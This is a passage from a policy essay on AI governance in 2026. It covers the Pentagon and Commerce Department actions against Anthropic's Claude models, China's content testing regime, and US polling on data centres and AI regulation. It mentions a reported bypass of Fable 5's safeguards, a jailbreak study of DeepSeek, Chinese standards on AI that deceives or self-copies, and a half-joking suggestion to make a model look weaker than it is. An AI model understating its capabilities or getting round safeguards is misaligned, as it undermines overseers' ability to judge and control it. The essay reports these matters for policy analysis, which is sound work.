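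In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law on government purchasing, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority thought Claude presented such a risk because Anthropic trains it with restrictions that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

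The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The full court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this case.

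The blacklisting did little to slow AI, but it matters to anyone who wants governments to have more power over developers. A military can reasonably want tools that work when ordered, and it can buy them from someone else. Hegseth's announcement went much further, because it would have cut Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military. The appeals court's reasoning is also awkward for safety advocates, who want developers to train models to refuse dangerous tasks. The majority accepted those refusals as evidence of a security risk.

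Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeal, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

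Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the letter required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka finds it ironic that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had collected more personal information.

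Export law usually applies to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June 2026 order the first known use of export law against a particular frontier model. Bullock (2026), in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by notifying one company instead of publishing a rule. It isn't clear that the law covers remote use of a model. When someone in London sends a question to a model running in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether the company has exported anything.

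The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

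In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its side in more detail:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
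- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It works with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards more than 99 per cent of the time, but it interrupts harmless programming work more often.

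### Why the government acted

Both sides agree that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and who behaved unreasonably.

David Sacks gave what appears to be the administration's account in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the problem, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks found the refusal hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reputation for caution, since the company had itself described Mythos as dangerous and asked for regulation. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that the administration had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until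 the government's own defences were stronger.

Anthropic said the flaw was narrow, that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese one, and reported that all could reproduce the most serious result. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone. Anthropic also said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

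These accounts may be compatible. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the flaw was trivial, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull it voluntarily. Officials who knew less about AI safeguards could have been sincerely alarmed by the same demonstration. But their alarm would not explain why they took no similar action against GPT-5.5.

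Other explanations also circulated. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and another that the order simply continued the Pentagon's feud. The Next Web, citing only anonymous sources, mentions a fear that a group linked to China might get access. The quick reversal is some evidence against revenge, because a government bent on hurting Anthropic could have kept the models offline for much longer. Nothing made public so far settles the question.

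### How supporters of regulation judged the order

Mowshowitz wants more government oversight of AI, but he thought the order was terrible. He objected that officials had acted without warning, out of malice or a deep misunderstanding of how safeguards work, though he did not assume that Anthropic was right about the facts. He couldn't tell whether the government had demanded that Anthropic fix one flaw, which is reasonable, or that there never be another, which is impossible because no useful model can resist every attack. He also rejected the idea that people who ask for regulation have no right to complain about it, since wanting some regulation doesn't mean accepting a destructive form of it.

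Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme concern about security, but he called it "cartoonish" either way. He found it baffling that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using an American chatbot. His essay *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026), published four days after the order, compares the situation to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, whose officials boast that they will never license medicines, until one company warns them about its own product.

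Another critic, Mozilla's chief technology officer Krikorian, was more worried about the missing procedure. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay published by Transformer, he complains that the government had no published threshold, no written technical finding, no way for Anthropic to contest the decision and no independent review. He also thinks the order hurt defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in one release of its Firefox browser, and more than 80 security specialists called the shutdown reckless. His argument that similar models were already available is weaker than it sounds, because he admits that none had been shown to equal Mythos.

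Safety advocates had a more specific worry, that the order slowed the wrong company. Many of them hope that a careful developer will gain a lead and use it for safety work. Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, and Anthropic later delayed a training run to work on alignment and security. If Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers, an order against it alone is the kind of restriction that raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Anthropic's competitors lost nothing and may have concluded that warning the government about a dangerous model hurts a company's business.

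That worry depends on a flattering view of Anthropic, which kept selling Fable 5 after officials had asked it to stop. Anthropic also probably lost little research, because the delay was a single interruption of 18 days, unlike the repeated waits that Gould and Bostock modelled, and the company could keep using its previous models.

### The case that the order helped

The order showed that the American government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. For years, people had told safety advocates that this would never happen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, said that such a ban could come just as suddenly. Liron Shapira, another advocate of a pause, welcomed the precedent even though he thought the order was spiteful and stupid. Their ally Eliezer Yudkowsky was less sure about it. He liked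 that it weakened the belief that governments will never restrain AI companies, but disliked that the order singled out one company and might not last.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime, and notes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long asked for something similar. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was also more sympathetic to the order than most commentators were. It argues that a way around the model's safeguards was a fair reason for concern, because Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without them. It suggests that a government willing to block a model over hacking could also stop companies from fully automating AI research, which would matter far more to a safety advocate than 18 days without Fable 5.

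Ball pointed out that the June 2026 order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models in their own work. He called this plausibly the first regulation of self-improving AI, though an accidental one. Most proposals for testing models before release would not cover such internal use.

The commitments are a real but modest gain. Anthropic says they partly reflect work it was already doing with the government, and that the industry standard would be voluntary. None of them limits what Anthropic may train. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government preview before their wider release in July, so the effect extended beyond Anthropic. But the government had already asked for early access in the executive order of 2 June, and it is hard to say how much the shutdown added. At about the same time, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center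 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its evaluations. Unpublished tests do less to inform voters, other governments or outside researchers.

### How China regulates what models say

China's rules on AI content grew out of its control of the internet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, already required websites and social networks to remove political criticism. It then pursued the same aims in regulating software that recommends or writes content.

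The first tool was a registry. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the data an algorithm uses and the company's own assessment of its security risks, but the public sees only a short summary.

Stricter interim measures for generative AI took effect in China on 15 August 2023. They require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country. A company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a chatbot, so the filing works much like a licence.

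A February 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is political content, and the others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company must also write two further sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 per cent of those in the other, which includes permissible questions about China's political system, history and leaders' achievements. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all.

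The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing models from large companies and start-ups, and that many of their questions were about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

The rules delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not release it to the general public until 31 August, after the new measures took effect. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors for advice, guessed at the necessary changes and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

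These delays affected releases much more than research. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so its engineers can train the next model while officials review the last one. The CAC may also have become faster. By its own count, it approved 238 generative AI services in 2024, bringing the total to 302 by the end of that year.

In 2023 Helen Toner and two co-authors argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese developers were further behind than Americans feared, and that censorship and strict regulation were part of the reason. The argument looks weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind. Nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done without the rules, but if censorship were a severe handicap, DeepSeek and Alibaba probably wouldn't have come so close to the frontier with far fewer chips.

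Chinese officials also softened the rules when they threatened to hold back the country's AI companies. A draft from April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version calls for effective steps to improve accuracy. Safety advocates who hope political control will slow AI should expect a government that wants strong AI companies to loosen its rules whenever they seriously hold those companies back.

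### From censorship to other risks

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied how China makes its AI rules, argued in 2023 that the registry and the security assessments could later serve other purposes. Officials were learning to question developers about their models, and engineers were learning to write standards for them. If he was right, even rules made for censorship could help with later safety regulation.

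China has to some extent reused its content standards for safety. Besides its 31 risks, the February 2024 document tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make malware or biological weapons. The same standards committee published a broader framework for AI safety that September, and a second version a year later dealt at greater length with the loss of human control. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules to protect users of chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers would have to deal with emotional dependence and talk of suicide, and popular services would have to undergo a security assessment, a tool originally built for censorship.

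The compulsory tests show much less sign of this. The passage about deception and weapons has no required questions or pass mark, and the frameworks are voluntary. A developer can therefore fail because of what its chatbot says about Xi, but the standard has no equivalent test for whether the chatbot helps someone make a virus. Some of the specialised work on extreme risks also developed outside the internet regulator. The Chinese body that presents itself abroad as the counterpart of Britain's and America's AI safety institutes, founded in 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes.

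China's political tests cover little of a model's safety. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but the gap is very large for a model from a country that requires security assessments.

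Political training may make a model less safe. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that another DeepSeek model wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, but about 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike could only guess at the cause, but one possibility is that training a model to react badly to certain political subjects also affects its work on harmless tasks that mention them.

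### Comparing the two

| | American order of June 2026 | China's rules on AI content |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | A letter under export law, to one company | Published regulations and a technical standard |
| **Predictability** | No warning and no stated threshold | Known steps and pass marks, but some unexplained failures |
| **Scope** | Two models, for all foreign nationals, including employees | Every generative AI service for the mainland public, but not internal use |
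| **Appeal** | Negotiation, with little prospect of ordinary court review | Revision and another attempt, with little prospect of a lawsuit |
| **What remained** | Voluntary commitments and a precedent | A permanent regulator, a registry and testing standards |

China's system is much easier to plan for than America's. A start-up in Hangzhou can read the standard, prepare its questions and expect its competitors to do the same. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the American government before releasing the model, but still lost it in an evening.

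A company's chance to appeal differs less between the United States and China than one might expect. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control law from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still claim that an order violates the constitution. In the Pentagon case, a judge blocked the measures against Anthropic within weeks, so whether American courts can restrain an official depends on which law the official uses. Chinese companies can in theory sue a regulator, but judges there answer to the Communist Party, and a developer that needs approval for its next product has a strong reason to cooperate.

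On paper, China also has the stronger lasting controls. The CAC could add questions about biological weapons to its tests and apply them to every public chatbot in the country within months. The United States has promises from Anthropic and the precedent of a letter. Lawfare argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to create a framework with proper standards and a defined process. Until then, officials will probably be tempted to use the same kind of order again, which Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes is much faster than even a temporary restraining order, one of the fastest tools a court has.

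The Chinese rules are orderly, but that does not make them more legitimate. Their main purpose is to stop people from reading criticism of their government, and the people who would object cannot do so freely. A safety advocate who judged rules only by their clarity could therefore end up approving of censorship.

### Powers that outlast their first use

The events of 2026 give people who fear AI two reasons to be careful about concluding that any power to stop a model is worth having, whatever officials use it for at first.

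One problem is that officials can use the power against the people safety advocates want to protect. By Judge Lin's account, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Months later, another department shut down Anthropic's best models. Even if the two decisions were unrelated, an executive at another company could reasonably wonder whether they were connected. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the risk of another sudden shutdown made those plans uncertain. A company in that position will be more hesitant to refuse a contract or publish an alarming test result. Mowshowitz also quotes a half-joking suggestion that OpenAI should make its next model look weaker than it is. Advocates rely on developers to be open about what their models can do, so they would lose a lot if companies took that advice.

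The other reason is that when a government restricts who may use a model, the users it approves still have it. When the government partly lifted the June controls, a selected group of American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back while the public still had no access. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using a Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks. Rules that reserve the best models for officials and companies they approve of may well keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they also increase one of the dangers Masley lists, that a small group will use AI to lock in a totalitarian government. China has gone further in the same direction, since its regulator can shape what chatbots tell hundreds of millions of people.

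The usual reply is that governments already have these powers. Safety advocates did not write Lutnick's letter, and refusing to praise the order would not have repealed the export law behind it, which existed before June. One of Mowshowitz's readers went further and argued that educating officials will not help because politicians will never think like AI researchers, so any safety plan has to work with the CEOs and politicians we have. This is a good argument for expecting more orders like the one in June and for having written limits, which matter most when the person in charge is careless or vindictive.

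An advocate could have welcomed the government's power to halt a model and still asked it to apply one standard to every developer. If the ability that worried officials was too dangerous for the public, the order should also have covered GPT-5.5 and the other models that Anthropic says could reproduce the result. Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. For many safety advocates, that would have been much better than shutting down one company, and harder to mistake for a grudge. The administration showed no interest in a common standard. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry", which suggests that the government could halt a model in June only because it could act against one company at a time.

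## What surveys and experiments show about public motives and legitimacy

Americans worry about losing control of AI and about losing their jobs to it in roughly equal numbers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). Democrats and Republicans agreed on both aims, but Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm and Republicans cared more about competing with China.

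This does not prove that safety advocates have a large audience, because respondents could call every goal very important without choosing between them. Respondents might also have taken "human control" to mean anything from preventing an AI takeover to keeping a driver in a truck. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also brought up the film *Terminator*. He might support a law about self-driving trucks, a law about dangerous AI, or both.

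### Reasons from a list and reasons in people's own words

Pollsters have asked more precise questions about data centres, though the answers depend heavily on whether the pollster supplies the reasons. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) describes a national Quinnipiac poll from March that offered opponents three possible reasons: electricity costs, water use and noise. People who opposed data centres for fear of extinction had no option that matched their reason.

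Issues & Insights (2026) published a poll in August that asked which effect of a large data centre nearby would concern people most. Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain their views in their own words in an April web survey, then grouped the answers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and The Washington Times (2026) report the results.

| Reason | Quinnipiac: list, several answers allowed | Issues & Insights: list, one answer | Gallup: own words |
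|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or living costs | 72% | 37% | 20% |
| Water | 64% | 13% | 18% |
| Noise | 41% | 14%, with other environmental effects | Part of the 16% who mentioned pollution |
| AI itself | No such option | No such answer reported | 14–27% |

The drop from 72 to 20 per cent is striking, even though the Issues & Insights figures cover everyone in the sample and the others cover only opponents. A list reminds people of things they care about but might not think to write down, but it also makes it easy to agree with a reason they had never considered. The real importance of electricity bills is probably somewhere between the two figures.

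Masley based the range for AI on Gallup's finding that 14 per cent of opponents gave negative views of AI as a reason and 13 per cent gave specific concerns about it. Gallup didn't say how many were in both groups, and it published no separate counts for catastrophe, job losses or distrust of companies. In its March poll, 71 per cent of adults opposed a local data centre, so at most about 19 per cent of all adults opposed one and gave a reason to do with AI. That upper limit is around 50 million people, an unknown fraction of whom fear a catastrophe.

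Other polls give a little evidence about the missing reasons. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 21 per cent chose job losses as their biggest concern as AI improves, behind electricity costs (29 per cent) and blackouts (24 per cent). Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 per cent of voters see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35 per cent in 2019. But Masley notes that only 5 per cent strongly disapprove of Google and 8 per cent of Amazon, so people may be more hostile to the phrase "Big Tech" than to the companies themselves.

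For *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (March 2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January, asking about effects rather than reasons. Respondents said whether data centres were mostly good or bad for each of five things. Thirty-nine per cent said they were bad for the environment and 38 per cent said they were bad for home energy costs, but more people thought they were good for local jobs (25 per cent) than bad (15 per cent). Half of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans said data centres were bad for the environment. The gap was smaller on energy costs, at 44 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans.

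A quarter of Pew's respondents had never heard of data centres, and opinion has hardened since. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* compares polls of registered voters from August 2025 and May 2026, the second of 4,118 people. Opposition to a data centre near home rose from about four in ten to seven in ten. The share who blamed new data centres "a lot" for rising electricity prices rose from 28 per cent to more than half, roughly doubling in every political group. By August 2026, three-quarters opposed a nearby data centre, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Quinnipiac's July release covered only Pennsylvania, where 74 per cent of voters were opposed, according to Food & Water Watch's *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers* (2026).

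### Whether people are judging the building or AI

Some pollsters think data centres have become a symbol of AI. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8 per cent of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that people's views of AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did.

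Milltown's figures are hard to reconcile with others, though. It found that 34 per cent would oppose a data centre near home, while Heatmap found 70 per cent in the same month. The two polls asked different questions and recruited people differently, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on any one percentage.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but used data centres to pass judgement on the AI industry. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to say how much of the opposition to data centres this explains.

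An earlier survey suggested otherwise. In November 2025, Harvard's Stephen Ansolabehere had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about four kinds of industrial project. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), people weighed the benefits of data centres against the burdens, much as they did for the other projects. Their expectations about local quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor he measured. But he did not ask what they thought of AI, so his analysis could not have detected any influence from those opinions.

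The best evidence for Masley's view that the backlash is mostly about the data centre buildings comes from two surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in the spring of 2026 to 61 per cent in the summer (when the sample was 1,320 adult citizens), while expectations about AI hardly changed. Among people who never used AI, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users, yet the two groups opposed data centres almost equally (64 and 60 per cent).

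Both sides may be partly right. Distrust of AI could help explain who opposes data centres at any given time, while higher bills and news coverage could explain why there are more opponents than last year. If so, a safety advocate who joined the backlash because it grew so fast would be gaining allies who mostly hadn't changed their minds about AI.

### Whether opponents would stay in the coalition

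Opposition to data centres grew between the two Annenberg surveys, but demand for AI regulation did not. In both surveys, about 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This suggests that people who turned against data centres between the surveys either already wanted AI regulation or still don't want it.

The totals also set a minimum for the overlap. If 61 per cent oppose local data centres and 68 per cent want more AI regulation, at least 29 per cent must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 129 per cent. So somewhere between nearly half and all of the opponents want more regulation. The same calculation gives very different minimums for each party.

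| | Oppose local data centres | Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Smallest possible share of opponents who want more regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 69% | 80% | 71% |
| Republicans | 54% | 58% | 22% |
| All adults | 61% | 68% | 48% |

The real overlap is probably well above these minimums. But wanting more regulation of AI is very different from wanting targeted safety regulation. Someone who answered "too little" might have been thinking of children's safety online or of privacy, which respondents rated as the area AI would harm most.

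Support for a moratorium is also broad. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* found 66 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans in favour of a national one. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that supported the GAIN AI Act, suggests that much of this support might not last if electricity bills stopped rising. In the July poll, conducted for ARI, Morning Consult asked 2,202 voters to imagine a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. Under those conditions, 58 per cent would allow it and 24 per cent would stop it.

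The 24 per cent are the opponents a safety advocate could most rely on after a deal on bills, though some of them may care about water or traffic. The question also combined three conditions, so nobody can tell how much the money and the review each mattered.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent would accept only more than $1 million. The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about 2 per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site at Bernstein's rough figure of $10 billion per gigawatt, so a developer could conceivably afford it. These answers support Leicht's view that developers could buy off most local resistance, though people may name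 a different price when a real company makes an offer.

Claims that a message wins people over need more care. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, reports a "net +22 shift" towards data centres after telling voters about a pledge to protect ratepayers. This appears to be the share who said the message made them more supportive minus the share who said it made them less supportive, rather than a 22-point rise in support. A person who moves from strong opposition to slightly weaker opposition counts as much as one who changes sides. For this reason, Masley retracted a claim about a 31-point jump in support.

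AP-NORC respondents rated protecting workers as highly as keeping AI under human control, but none of these surveys shows whether respondents would lose interest in AI policy if workers kept their jobs. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people again after a year of low unemployment.

### Who proposes a rule, and why

A restriction could lose support if people learn that its backers have selfish or partisan reasons. The clearest sign of this in American opinion comes from a February 2026 POLITICO poll, which found that views of data centres swing when people associate a project with President Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). By July, opinion had grown more polarised by party (Long and Blaeser, 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*). Associating an AI testing law with a politician could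 probably change people's views of it too.

However, someone who dislikes Trump may reject his project even while believing that he wants it for good reasons, so attitudes to the sponsor are an imperfect measure of beliefs about the motive. A cleaner test keeps the policy and the sponsor fixed and changes only the stated reason.

*Sustainability or Profitability?* (2015), by Gerdien de Vries and colleagues, reports a series of experiments on energy companies that invested in environmental measures. People suspected greenwashing less when the company gave an economic reason than when it gave an environmental one. This fits Critch's advice to be open about what allies want. But people expect companies to seek profit, and they may be less forgiving of a governor who admits to protecting a local industry.

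Researchers could use the same method to study trade measures such as the American limits on imported shrimp. They could tell some people that the law protects sea turtles and others that it protects American boat owners, then ask both groups whether it is fair. The WTO's ruling on that law doesn't show how voters would react to the motive.

People also care who makes the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. The June 2026 order against Anthropic therefore came from the part of government that the fewest voters would have picked. AP-NORC later found that 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Congress may not be trusted more, since 39 per cent in the same AP-NORC poll said that neither party could do a good job on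 AI.

### Talk of a race with China

Opponents of a slowdown often warn that China will get ahead. When pollsters put this to voters as a choice, caution usually wins.

- In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In a Noble Predictive Insights poll from June 2026, 54 per cent said that more data centres were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026). Twenty-nine per cent said they were important for national security and competing with China.
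- The Rainey Center read voters eight arguments for data centres. Arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation all did better than the one about China.

The Fox wording makes caution attractive, since almost no one opposes managing risks. A question about whether Americans should wait while China built a more powerful AI might produce a different majority. AP-NORC did not force respondents to choose, and found that slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important.

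These polls measure how people choose between two arguments. They do not show how much support for AI regulation falls when a politician talks about a race with China, because they had no randomly assigned control group that heard nothing about China. A useful experiment would ask everyone about the same testing law, after showing a random half a short warning about China's progress. It should also include a version in which China has agreed to the same tests, since the race argument is much weaker if both sides slow down.

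### When a weak measure reduces support for a strong one

Masley fears that a moratorium could satisfy voters who might otherwise demand stronger laws. The closest experimental evidence on this comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a mild policy can undermine a stronger one.

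In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants were less likely to support a strong policy, a tax on carbon emissions, when a milder one was also available. The milder policy was a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. Electricity companies would automatically enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower even though the nudge does not make the tax less effective or stop a government from adopting both.

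Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Consistent with this, when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax. People still liked the nudge just as much.

A data centre moratorium could similarly reduce public support for a law requiring tests of frontier models, particularly if its sponsors present it as the answer to dangerous AI. Safety advocates who support a moratorium could tell voters that one state's ban would probably delay AI by hours. The climate experiments suggest that this disclosure might protect support for testing without reducing support for the moratorium.

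How far the result applies to AI is uncertain. The nudge and the tax were both meant to cut emissions, so people could see them as substitutes. Someone who wants a moratorium to protect the water supply has no reason to think it also addresses models that help make biological weapons. The crowding out should therefore be weakest among local residents and strongest among people who already worry about AI and are glad that somebody has acted.

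The two policies also differ in what they cost voters. A carbon tax makes petrol and heating more expensive, which gives people a reason to look for an easier solution. Most voters wouldn't notice the cost of testing frontier models, so they have less reason to look for an excuse to avoid it. The companies that would pay for the tests do have a reason, and they could point to a moratorium as proof that the government had already done enough.

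Evidence from outside the laboratory shows little sign of crowding out so far. Local restrictions spread during the first half of 2026, yet the share of Annenberg survey respondents who said the government had done too little on AI stayed the same. California's climate policies also built on each other for years. Neither case is a proper test, because other things changed at the same time and might have hidden any crowding out.

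### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody has published an experiment on whether a moratorium reduces support for safety laws, or on whether people reject an AI restriction once they learn that its backers want to protect an industry, though one survey could test both.

To test crowding out, researchers would randomly split a national sample into three groups and ask everyone whether they support a law requiring outside experts to test frontier models.

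| Group | What people read first |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing about data centres |
| B | Their state has just banned large new data centres for a year |
| C | The same news, with an estimate that the ban will delay AI by 5 to 10 hours |

Lower support in B than in A would confirm Masley's fear. If support recovered in C, that would mean disclosure works as it did for the carbon tax. If support were higher in B than in A, that would mean the moratorium was preparing people for stronger rules.

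To test the effect of motive, five other groups would read the same moratorium, each with a different reason attributed to the governor who proposed it: preventing a catastrophe, lowering bills, protecting local firms, punishing a company that had criticised the governor, or both preventing a catastrophe and lowering bills. The last version matters most to safety advocates because it describes an open alliance. To measure legitimacy as well as popularity, the researchers should also ask whether the rule is fair and whether people would accept it if they had voted against it and lost.

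A study like this would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 68 to 63 per cent. For a moratorium that half the public supports, it would need nearer 1,600 per group. The eight groups together would need about 12,000 people, somewhat more than Pew surveyed in January.

The researchers should then interview the same people a few months later. Before asking again about the testing law, they could tell a random half that data centre developers now have to pay the full cost of their electricity. Opponents of data centres who heard this and still wanted the law would be the durable part of the coalition. A smaller version with state legislators and their staff would also be worthwhile, because they decide whether a second bill gets a hearing and may feel that a moratorium has settled the matter even when their voters do not.

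## Whether mixed-motive politics helps or blocks later safety laws

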